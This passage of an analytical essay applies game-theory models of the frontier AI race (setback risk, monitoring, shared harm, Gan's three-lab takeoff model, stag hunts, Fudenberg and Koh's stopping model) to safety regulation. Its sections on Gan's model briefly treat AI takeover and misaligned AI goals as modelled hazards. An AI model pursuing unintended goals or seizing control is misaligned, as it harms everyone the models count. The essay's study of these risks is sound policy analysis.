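For a technology with a setback risk of 0.2, unsafe development wins without monitoring, and developers earn 1.6 per round. With a detection probability of 0.5, both safe strategies beat unsafe development, and developers earn 1 per round. They would earn 1.2 if they all stayed unsafe under the same monitoring.

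At a detection probability of 0.75, the dilemma disappears, because safety is now best for the group as well. Monitoring removes the dilemma by making unsafe development worse, without making safe development better. Developers still earn 1, compared with 1.6 when nobody was checking. A regulator who looked only at whether developers' conduct matched the group's interest would miss this drop in earnings.

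When the setback risk is high, Han and colleagues find that an intermediate level of monitoring gives the highest welfare. Some monitoring helps safe developers win. Further monitoring probably does little except take income from the few who are still unsafe.

The effect is stronger if customers have long memories. Han and colleagues consider a developer that loses its sales for many rounds after being caught once. This changes nothing in a short race, but in a long one, if the developer loses sales for a substantial part of the race, the result is the same as if it were certain to be caught in every round. A regulator that publishes the names of offenders may therefore not need to inspect often, but it may also deter risks that were worth taking.

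All these figures include detection only as lost sales. Customers who stop buying an unsafe product may be protecting themselves from it, but the model gives that protection no value.

### More developers

With N developers, each gets one Nth of the market but still pays the full cost of its own precautions. Without detection, the group threshold rises to N × c/b, but the threshold for conditionally safe developers stays at c/b. In the running example, three developers are too cautious when the risk is between 0.25 and 0.75. With four, a safe developer's share of the market just covers the cost of its precautions, so unsafe development is better for the group at any risk below 1.

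More developers therefore strengthen the case for safety rules in a short race but weaken it in a long one. The result for long races depends on the market having a fixed size. If new developers bring in new customers, or if companies share the cost of safety tests, the group threshold may not rise.

### Does the case for encouraging risk hold up?

The zone of excessive caution between 0.25 and 0.5 depends on a questionable assumption in the payoff formulas. Han and colleagues say that setback risk grows with the share of rounds in which a developer skips precautions. Against an unsafe rival, a conditionally safe developer skips them in every round but the first, so it should face almost the same risk as its rival. The formulas give it no risk, which is why the first table shows it earning a full 2. With the risk included, it earns 2(1 − p_r), and the condition becomes 1 + 2(1 − p_r) > 4(1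 − p_r), or p_r > 0.5. This is the same as the group threshold, so the zone disappears. The same holds for any number of developers.

Monitoring can still produce too much caution after this correction. The correction doesn't affect always-safe developers, because they never skip precautions. With a detection probability of 0.5, they beat unsafe developers at any setback risk, although the group would earn more from unsafe development when the risk is below 0.33. The warning against heavy monitoring is therefore better supported than the general advice to encourage risk.

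Han and colleagues say they want to encourage speedy innovation in a long race. But in their model the market is the same size however fast anyone moves, and the prize in a long race is negligible, so the group gains from unsafe development only by saving money on precautions. If precautions cost 0.1 per round instead of 1, the group threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and skipping them is worthwhile in hardly any races. A long race in which faster work created new products and customers might justify more risk, but that would need a different model.

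The calculation also counts only the developers' payoffs. At a setback risk of 0.4, each developer gains 0.2 per round when all are unsafe, so harm to outsiders worth more than 0.2 per developer would outweigh the gain. At any setback risk between 0.25 and 0.5, the gain would be cancelled by harm worth 0.5 per developer, a quarter of what an unsafe developer earns before setbacks.

Finally, to apply this advice, the regulator has to know which race is under way. Suppose the setback risk is 0.4 and the regulator can either require precautions or let developers skip them. Letting them skip gains 0.2 per developer per round if the race has a million rounds, and loses 4.8 if it has 100. Skipping therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the regulator is more than 96 per cent sure that the race is the long one.

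### Which race is frontier AI in?

To place the race for the most capable AI systems, one would need to know how large the prize is, how soon somebody will win it and how much developers earn in the meantime. Only the earnings are reasonably well known. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. If their revenue stayed at that level, the prize would have to be $200 billion to match their combined revenue over a race with two years left, or $1 trillion if the race had ten years left. These figures are rough, because revenue is growing and is not the same as profit. Still, a company that expects to automate most office work could easily imagine a prize that large.

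The strongest recent case that the race will end soon comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This means roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

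Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. They do not know why the model was wrong, and they say the new analysis may contain errors.

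Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts gives some reason to take short estimates seriously. The general public and forecasters with strong records in geopolitics did worst, and AI experts also underestimated the pace of progress. Todd expected AI to reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

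Revenue also exceeded forecasts. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Higher revenue makes the race longer because developers have more to lose before the finish, whereas faster technical progress makes it shorter by bringing the prize closer. Forecasters underestimated both, so their errors don't show whether the race is short or long.

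*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) doubts that AI explains as much of Anthropic's acceleration as some estimates assumed. If AI made researchers seven times faster, as those estimates assumed, Tadepalli calculates that Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than give up its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers about similar trade-offs, and their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Tadepalli thinks extra computing power for experiments may explain much of the rest of Anthropic's acceleration. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on real work inside AI companies. Extrapolations from benchmarks overestimated the length of tasks that AI could reliably complete by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google.

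Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether the race has a finish at all. They argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that no particular level of capability will suddenly transform the economy, because businesses take decades to adopt a new technology. They also expect rivals to catch up quickly with whoever is first. In the model's terms, the race would offer only market earnings, with no large prize, and it would be long however fast capabilities improved. Tadepalli observes that Google DeepMind has returned to the frontier after many people had written it off, which fits this view.

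Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, has since added a condition, defending the same framework "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, breaks the pattern. Lifland and colleagues expect recursive self-improvement soon, so the disagreement is partly about whether faster research will give one company a lead that others can't close. Faster research alone doesn't prove that a company will gain such a lead.

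Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half and wants plans that would work with an early or a late finish. That seems wise, given how quickly the estimates change. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that their forecasts had barely changed. A sharp revision came 12 weeks later, much less time than most legislatures need to pass a law.

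### When developers believe the finish is near

Developers in the model copy whoever is earning more, so their beliefs about the future don't affect what they do. Real companies have to decide how much to spend on safety before anyone has won. Suppose developers in the running example think there is a 10 per cent chance that the race will take 100 rounds and a 90 per cent chance that it will take a million. The expected prize per round is then 10, more than twice the market earnings per round. If developers weigh their payoffs by these probabilities, conditionally safe development is risk-dominant only above a setback risk of about 0.70, much as in a short race. Because the prize is worth 2,500 rounds of market earnings, even a chance of little more than 1 per cent that the race will be short is enough to move them from too much caution to too little.

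If the race turns out to be long, the group threshold is still 0.5. With a risk between 0.5 and 0.7, developers would then have cut corners for a distant prize and left themselves all worse off. A regulator who correctly judged the race to be long would be wrong to encourage risk-taking in that range.

Fear of losing can have the same effect as hope of winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developers who would otherwise act responsibly may cut corners if they think the winner could turn its lead into a decisive advantage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes the extreme case, in which a state sees coming second as infinitely bad, so any safety work that slows it down looks irrational. Both arguments depend on what developers and states believe, whether or not the advantage is real, so a forecast can change the race it describes.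 Han and colleagues list rhetoric about how close AGI is among the influences their model omits. Lifland and colleagues published their forecast partly to argue for a pause, but a company could read the same dates as a reason to hurry.

For frontier AI, short-race incentives are the safer assumption, whether or not Narayanan and Kapoor prove right about the finish line, but that assumption does not fit every use of AI. In *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, Han, Santos and colleagues expected in 2021 that AI able to do anything a person can would take a very long time, whereas self-driving cars would soon be safer than average drivers. Forecasts now put general AI much sooner, but each field still has its own timescale. A company that makes software for reading X-rays may have steady sales, several lasting competitors and no prize that would end the contest. The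 race between such companies could be long even if the race between the suppliers of their underlying models is short.

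## Who bears the harm, and how much of the race that explains

In Han and colleagues' race model, a disaster hurts only the developer who caused it, not its rivals or anyone outside the race. The thresholds in the previous sections all depend on this assumption. If it is wrong, safety rules may raise welfare for some technologies that the model places in the innovation zone.

### Disasters that also hit rivals

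Han and colleagues extend their model so that when an unsafe developer has a disaster, a safe rival also loses a share γ of its payoff. This share ranges from 0, as in the original model, to 1, where the rival loses everything. On average, a safe developer facing an unsafe one gets its original payoff times 1 − γp_r, where p_r is the probability of a disaster.

In a short race, this changes neither threshold. A safe developer with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize and has only its market earnings left. In the main example, these are 0.6 per round, compared with about 50 for each of two safe developers. Losing the 0.6 to a rival's disaster would make almost no difference to which strategy does better.

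In a long race, only market earnings matter, and caution no longer protects a developer from its rival's disasters. Without detection, conditionally safe developers beat unsafe ones when the setback risk exceeds 0.25 if γ is 0, 0.33 if γ is 0.5 and 0.5 if γ is 1. The group threshold stays at 0.5, so the zone of excessive caution shrinks as γ rises and disappears when γ is 1. Han and colleagues conclude that shared risk improves welfare in a long race because it allows more beneficial innovation.

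In the extension, spreading the damage more widely seems to make everyone better off because only safe developers suffer from a rival's disaster. When both developers are unsafe, each still loses only through its own disasters, so the payoff that sets the group threshold includes no shared harm. If any disaster instead wiped out both developers, two unsafe developers would keep their gains only if neither had a disaster, which has a probability of (1 − p_r)² if the disasters are independent. In a short race with a speed advantage of 1.5, the group threshold would then fall from 0.33 to 0.18, while the competition threshold would fall only from 0.78 to 0.71, so the dilemma zone would grow. In a long race, the group threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.29, leaving less room for beneficial risk-taking.

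### People outside the race

Even with γ at 1, the only people who can lose anything are developers. The following illustration adds everyone else and is not part of the model of Han and colleagues. Suppose an unsafe short race ends in disaster with probability p_r, and a disaster destroys the prize B and costs outsiders D. By the model's accounting, safe development produces B. Unsafe development produces sB(1 − p_r), because it is s times as fast, but it also imposes an expected loss of p_r × D on outsiders. The two are equally good when B = sB(1 − p_r) − p_r × D, which gives

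**p_r = (s − 1)B / (sB + D).**

Below this boundary, unsafe development is best for developers and outsiders together. With a speed advantage of 1.5, the zones change as follows:

| Outsiders' loss in a disaster | Innovation zone | Dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.78 |
| As much as the prize | below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.78 |
| Ten times the prize | below 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.78 |

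The upper end of the dilemma zone doesn't move, because developers copy whoever earns more and outsiders' losses don't reduce developers' earnings. The formula includes the harm once per race, however quickly the race ends. If harm instead scaled with speed, as the prize does, because faster races meant more frequent disasters, the boundaries would be 0.17 and 0.03 instead of 0.20 and 0.04.

A policy that looks like over-regulation when only developers count may therefore be justified when outsiders count too. At a setback risk of 0.1, well inside the original innovation zone, a rule that enforces safety makes developers worse off, but it still raises total welfare if the harm to outsiders from a disaster would be more than 3.5 times the prize. Harm that large is unlikely from an app that sorts holiday photos but quite possible from software that controls a power grid.

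Outsiders can also gain from a successful technology, which raises the boundary again. If success benefits the public by ten times the prize and a disaster harms them by the same amount, the boundary is 0.21, compared with 0.04 when the public can only lose. A regulator who counted the harm to outsiders but not the benefits would set the boundary too low, the opposite of the mistake made by one who considered only developers.

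### Does the harm come back to the company?

A company ends up paying for some of the harm it does to others if victims sue, customers leave or governments impose fines. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this in the reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These filings must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, so kinds of harm that often cost companies money ought to appear there.

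One study matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies that supplied or used the system. In half the cases, the company did not list the type of risk involved either before the incident or in its next filing. This was true of 41 per cent of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations and 78 per cent of those that harmed society as a whole. Companies disclosed the type of risk behind 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2 per cent of harms such as disinformation and the concentration of power.

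Two incidents at Alphabet in November 2024 show the contrast. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings listed both before and after the incident. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, but the filings did not mention that type of risk.

Slow reporting does not explain the gap. Between 2016–19 and 2024–26, the share of system failures missing from the filings fell from 61 to 19 per cent. The share of harms to society missing from them fell only from 99 per cent before 2024 to 96 per cent since.

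This evidence is indirect because filings show what companies tell investors, not what an incident cost them. A very large company may also omit a harm it paid for because the sum was too small to matter to investors. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the sample. Even so, Allmendinger and colleagues found the pattern one would expect if companies pay for failures of their own products but seldom for damage spread across the public. That gap is the usual argument for taxes and liability, as in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

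### A catastrophe that nobody escapes

Some disasters would be so large that the developer would suffer along with its rivals and everyone else. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that this prospect need not restrain developers. Suppose two developers could each deploy a powerful AI at a cost of 1. It has an 80 per cent chance of working safely, in which case the first to deploy gains 10 and the other gets nothing. Otherwise there is a catastrophe and each loses 100.

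A developer can expect 8 − 20 − 1, or −13, if it goes first and −20 if its rival does. Going first is better by 7, although both would be better off if neither deployed. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the payoffs would be −193 and −200, and going first would still be better by 7. The size of the catastrophe cancels out because the developer faces it whoever goes first.

A developer that considers itself more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks the rival's system has only a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the advantage of going first rises from 7 to 17, or to 107 with the larger catastrophe.

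The argument depends on the other developer deploying just as soon, and at the same risk, if one holds back. If waiting might persuade the rival to wait too, or give researchers time to make the system safer, the size of the catastrophe matters again. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. That model concerns developers who have not yet started to race.

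### Three labs with one shared hazard

A developer can also reduce a shared danger by slowing down, but only partly, because its rivals add to the danger too. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of sharing the danger from the effect of competing for a prize. Gan models three AI companies, or labs, over a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

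The model's main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. It describes three companies, a takeoff of 18 months at full speed and a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The AI Futures Project offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed and the danger. Gan also calls them a scenario, not estimates. The model uses them as assumptions to calculate what would happen if the labs' incentives changed.

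Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 per cent, and each lab chooses a capability share that it keeps throughout the takeoff. Computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research, so cutting the capability share from 50 to 25 per cent extends the takeoff only from 18 months to about 22.

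Using a capable system adds some danger every month, and training a stronger one adds some with each gain in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both, and a year of it cuts all later danger by about 64 per cent. Slowing down means more months of exposure, but also more safety knowledge at each level of capability. If safety research taught the labs nothing, there would be no reason to slow them down, even with a rule that bound them all.

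A catastrophe at any lab destroys the businesses of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, every lab keeps its business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, but a lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other wins only 55 per cent of the time.

When one of the three labs slows down, all three become safer, but that lab alone bears the loss from the delay and counts only its own third of the benefit. Gan calls this the hazard externality. It covers only what the labs themselves stand to lose, since the model leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

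### The prize or the hazard?

Gan compares the race with a common rule, which sets the same research share for all the labs to maximise their joint value. Each arrangement has a "hurdle", the reduction in hazard that makes one more month of delay worthwhile. The hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe. At 1 per cent a month, the probability of catastrophe over a year is about 11 per cent.

Under a common rule, the hurdle is 0.25 per cent a month, the cost of receiving profits a month later. If labs count only a third of the safety benefit, the hurdle triples to 0.75 per cent. If they count the full benefit but compete for the prize, it rises to 2.75 per cent, 11 times the original. If they count only a third of the benefit and also compete, it is about 8.3 per cent, 33 times the original.

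| | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing, with both forces** | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Contest for the prize only** | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| **Hazard externality only** | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule, with neither** | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates. The other figures are Gan's own.

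The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers it by 63 points, or 91 per cent of the total, which leaves 9 per cent for the hazard externality. If the hazard externality is removed first, the risk falls by 42 points, and the contest accounts for the remaining 39 per cent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger is three times as willing to take risks for the prize, so part of the reduction can't be assigned to either cause alone. Gan also reports the average of the two orders, which attributes 65 per cent of the reduction to the contest.

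That answer changes with the level of danger. When Gan recalculates for a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 per cent if it is removed second. The average is 44 per cent, so the hazard externality now explains more than half. Removing only the contest would leave a risk of about 10 per cent, and removing only the hazard externality would leave about 8 per cent.

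The contest's share may also be overstated. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then makes the contest just strong enough for them to choose that amount. The contest's share therefore includes all the speed that the other forces in the model cannot explain. Some of that speed could come from pressures outside the model, such as the wish to earn more from customers.

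Labs may also think the danger is smaller. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, impatience and the hazard externality would push labs past a 50 per cent research share even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, although the question was not specifically about a full-speed takeoff. If the people who run AI companies hold similar views, making the prize less valuable might slow them less than the main scenario suggests.

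### One careful lab, or three open ones

A single lab achieves little by slowing down alone. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs. With a milder limit of 10 per cent, one lab acting alone achieves only a slightly larger fraction of the joint reduction, lowering the risk to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three adopt the limit. A pledge by all three to follow the common rule would not hold by itself, since each would gain by speeding up again.

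More safety work reduces the risk, but labs respond by racing faster. If every lab raises its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, their research share rises to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 54 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1 per cent. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, will not slow the race. In the model, though, raising every lab's safety share fivefold reduces risk slightly more than having one lab stop almost completely.

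In Gan's model, adding labs raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 per cent with two labs to 75 with three and 81 with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reached a similar result by dividing fixed resources among more firms, whereas Gan gives each new lab its own computing power. In the main version of Gan's model, a new lab adds to the total hazard only if it changes how fast the others go. If every lab instead brings its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as the industry grows, but the total risk still rises across the range Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

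Gan's most unexpected result is that open publication leads labs to choose the same slow pace as under the common rule, without anyone having to enforce a limit on research. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. Each lab's research also brings the finish closer for everyone and raises the danger for everyone in the same proportion, so no lab gains from speed at the others' expense.

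This need not contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model public knowledge of everyone's capabilities often makes a race more dangerous. Their teams learn who is ahead but cannot use one another's work, so the leader still has a lead to defend, whereas none of Gan's labs has a lead.

Real publication would fall well short of this. Gan points out that a delay of a few months would restore part of the contest, that labs could keep their best research private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. The model also covers only the danger from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It leaves out the risk that criminals or hostile states would misuse what the labs published, a common objection to releasing powerful AI openly.

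### Where the calibration fails

No strength of contest makes labs settle on a 50 per cent research share if the chance of catastrophe is low, or if the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed. The takeoff condition is a serious limitation because, according to Gan, the median forecasts in the AI Futures Project's own model run from 9 to 18 months.

With a 9-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals put 50 per cent of their computing power into research would do better either to stop almost completely or to go as fast as possible. When Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, labs still race if the takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months, putting 95 per cent of their computing power into research, the most that the model allows. A 36-month takeoff leaves the main results nearly unchanged.

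The calibration also fails if safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes. Gan bases this productivity on another of the AI Futures Project's example figures, a 40 per cent risk if the government capped the danger each company could create. Gan treats this as the risk after a 12-month pause, and the calibration fails if that risk would be above about 49 per cent. It also fails if more than about 79 per cent of the danger comes from having systems in use, because a slower takeoff then means much more exposure.

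The common rule also depends on how much the labs care about the future. Gan uses a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. At 9 per cent, which is not high for a private company, the common rule's hurdle would be 0.75 per cent a month. The labs would then jointly choose a takeoff of 55 months and accept a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they could agree to a delay of at most 12 months, the best common rule would give a takeoff of 30 months and a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

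The rule maximises only the labs' joint value, so 69 months is not the best pace for society either. Counting everyone else's losses in a catastrophe would favour an even slower takeoff, while counting the benefits of better AI to customers and patients would favour a faster one.

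## Is the obstacle competition or mistrust?

In Gan's model, a pledge by all three labs to slow down would fail because each could gain by breaking it. As in a prisoner's dilemma, someone would have to change the labs' payoffs. Some AI executives, however, say they would slow down if their rivals did too. If so, their situation is a stag hunt, and good evidence that their rivals will slow down may be enough.

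Dasdan (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI development has the structure of a many-player prisoner's dilemma, and that escaping it takes enforcement that hardly exists. But the argument holds only if developers' payoffs meet certain conditions. Dasdan notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis also analysed arms races as a stag hunt.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, presents a model in which mutual restraint can be stable when the potential harm is large enough. Despite the paper's title, this is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma.

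### What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. On another panel, Dario Amodei agreed that a slower pace would be better, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Transformer concluded that the executives were in a prisoner's dilemma.

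Their remarks fit a stag hunt just as well as a prisoner's dilemma. In both games the players prefer joint restraint to a joint race, so Hassabis could give the same answer in either. It would be more revealing to ask whether he would keep Google DeepMind paused if he knew that every rival had stopped and could not restart, because he would do so in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

Amodei's remark was also narrower than it looks when quoted alone, because he was talking about "geopolitical adversaries" (World Economic Forum transcript). If the United States stopped selling them advanced chips, he said, what remained would be competition "between me and Demis", which he was "very confident that we can work out". On that view, companies could overcome their own rivalry. A July 2026 statement by staff of rival labs is consistent with this, since it asked Washington to support tools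 for pacing and did not ask any company to slow down (Fortune, 2026).

### How likely does a disaster have to be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works out where one game turns into the other. Two sides each decide whether to build a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person. If neither builds, both get 0. A side that builds first loses control of its AI with probability p, and then both sides lose D. Otherwise, it gains W and the other side loses W. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, so the possible gain and loss of W cancel out and each side's expected payoff is −pD.

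A side whose rival has paused can expect (1 − p)W − pD from building. This is negative, and the game is a stag hunt, when

**p > W/(W + D).**

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at a risk of 10 per cent; if it is 99 times as bad, at 1 per cent. The post was a reply to Hunter Ash, a sceptic of AI safety concerns, who had written that deterrence could not work unless the risk was well above 50 per cent. That claim holds only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good.

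With W at 10 and D at 90, the payoffs to one side are as follows. If neither builds, each gets 0.

| Risk of disaster | It builds, rival pauses | It pauses, rival builds | Both build | Game | Confidence in the rival needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | −14 | −4.5 | prisoner's dilemma | no level is enough |
| 11% | −1 | −18.8 | −9.9 | stag hunt | 90% |
| 20% | −10 | −26 | −18 | stag hunt | 44% |

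The last column, which is not in the post, shows that an agreement becomes possible in a stag hunt but not necessarily likely. Just above the crossover, a side should pause only if it is about 90 per cent sure that its rival will. Pausing becomes risk-dominant only above a risk of 18 per cent. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk put the risk at 10 per cent or more. At exactly 10 per cent, a developer with these payoffs should pause only if it is certain that its rival will.

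The post is also right that the crossover doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, but the confidence each side needs in the other does. If the harm from losing is 50 instead of 10, the game is still a stag hunt at a risk of 20 per cent, but the confidence needed rises from 44 to 71 per cent. Fear of a rival can therefore prevent an agreement that both sides want, even though neither would break it if it were sure the other would keep it.

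Readers of the post questioned its payoffs. One suggested that winning might be as good as a disaster would be bad, or better, because the winner could use vast resources for whatever it valued. If the two were equal in size, the crossover would move to 50 per cent. The reader added that success could greatly extend the lives of the people in charge. The author doubted that government officials think this way but allowed that the heads of labs might. In another reply, the author said that if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, pausing could be best whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma. The crossover therefore depends on how particular people value outcomes that nobody has experienced, so the 10 per cent figure is only an illustration.

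In Han and colleagues' short race, by comparison, the crossover is at a setback risk of two thirds when the speed advantage is 1.5. It is much higher because an unsafe developer in that race can lose only what it has gained.

In either game, a promise to pause is weak evidence that a side will pause. Even a side that intends to build has a reason to promise restraint, because it does better if its rival pauses. At a risk of 20 per cent, it gets −10 if the rival pauses and −18 if the rival builds. An essay in Time argued that people can talk their way out of such traps, but it also mentioned commitments that others can observe, and these matter more than talk. The essay warned that calling AI an arms race strengthens developers' belief that they need to pursue their own interests, and in a stag hunt that belief can be enough to start the race.

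### Two firms that can see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other. Both develop their technology at the same fixed speed until they decide to stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Pushing the most advanced technology further creates a risk of disaster, which would end both firms' profits for good. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

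Suppose a firm's rival has just stopped. If the firm continues a little longer, its profits will grow by some percentage, but it may lose everything. It should continue only while the growth rate of its profits is higher than the hazard. The stopping point is the first moment when each of two level firms would stop if the other did.

This example uses numbers from one of the paper's charts and counts time in years. Better technology makes each firm's product more valuable at a rate of 0.3 a year. When the firms are level, a firm that moves ahead also takes customers from its rival, which adds another 0.5. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows by about half each year. The stopping point comes after about three and a half years, when the hazard reaches 0.8, the sum of the two gains.

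If the firms can observe each other perfectly, the race cannot go past this point in any equilibrium. When one firm stops there, the other sees it immediately and stops too, because continuing alone would bring more danger than gain. Each firm therefore knows that it can end the race by stopping, and neither has a reason to go on. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms, because each firm that stops can count on the rest to follow.

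This is still far from what the firms would choose together. Under a common limit, neither would win customers from the other, so only the 0.3 would count, and they would stop after about one year. The chance of a disaster before they stopped would be 22 per cent, compared with 78 per cent if they raced to the stopping point. The example shows that competition can do great damage even when firms trust each other completely and hide nothing, though its numbers are not estimates for AI.

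The limit on the race also depends on firms being unable to restart once they stop. If they could restart, the threat of doing so might prolong the race or lead both to stop earlier. The limit also depends on the danger ending when development does. If systems already built stay dangerous, firms respond to how fast the risk is growing rather than how high it is. A uniformly higher risk then prolongs the race, because firms have less left to lose.

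### When news travels slowly

Now suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay. The firm that stops first loses ground during the delay, and the danger continues because its rival is still developing. If the delay is long enough, stopping first is never worthwhile against a rival that will keep going until it learns of the stop. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, and a disaster is certain to happen eventually. There is still another equilibrium in which both firms stop, but neither firm can reach it alone.

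The delay may have to be very long to sustain an endless race. In the paper's main example, the firms are already past the stopping point, and the hazard is 1 a year, which means a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a year. A year's progress raises a firm's own profits by about 65 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 22 per cent. Firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year. Under these assumptions, endless racing sustains itself only if the average delay is more than 15 years. If the firms were much less patient, with a discount rate of 50 per cent, the threshold would be three years. Slow detection alone is therefore a weak explanation for an endless race in this example.

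With faster detection, the race ends in every equilibrium, but each firm would rather the other stopped first, so both keep racing for a while. Fudenberg and Koh show that, once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

### Three levels of trust

Mistrust has a much stronger effect. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh measure trust by the probability that the rival is not of this kind. In the example above, with an average delay of two years, the results are:

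| Trust in the rival | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| **Low** (below 9%) | Both race until disaster, in every equilibrium |
| **Medium** (9% to 17%) | They may stop immediately or race until disaster |
| **High** (above 17%) | Two rational firms probably stop, more surely as trust rises |

At a trust level of 50 per cent, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 per cent.

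These boundaries are low because the danger is so extreme that even a small chance of ending it is worth a lot. The firms need more trust in each other when the technology is less dangerous. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, they would race until disaster in every equilibrium unless each had at least 38 per cent trust in the other.

More transparency can make it harder for firms to stop racing before it makes it easier. Two firms can stop at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and wait for the other to follow. Fast detection helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival will soon respond. But it undermines an agreement to stop together, because a firm loses little by continuing until it confirms that its rival has stopped, and if both firms do this, neither stops.

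At a trust level of about 8 per cent in the same example, the firms can both stop at an agreed moment if the average delay is more than 2.3 years. If the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, they race until disaster in every equilibrium. If it is shorter still, one firm is willing to stop first. This reversal occurs only when trust is between about 7 and 12 per cent, so it is a warning about half-finished monitoring, not a general argument for secrecy. An agreement that bound both firms at the same moment would avoid the problem, since neither could wait to see what the other did.

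### Slowing down instead of stopping

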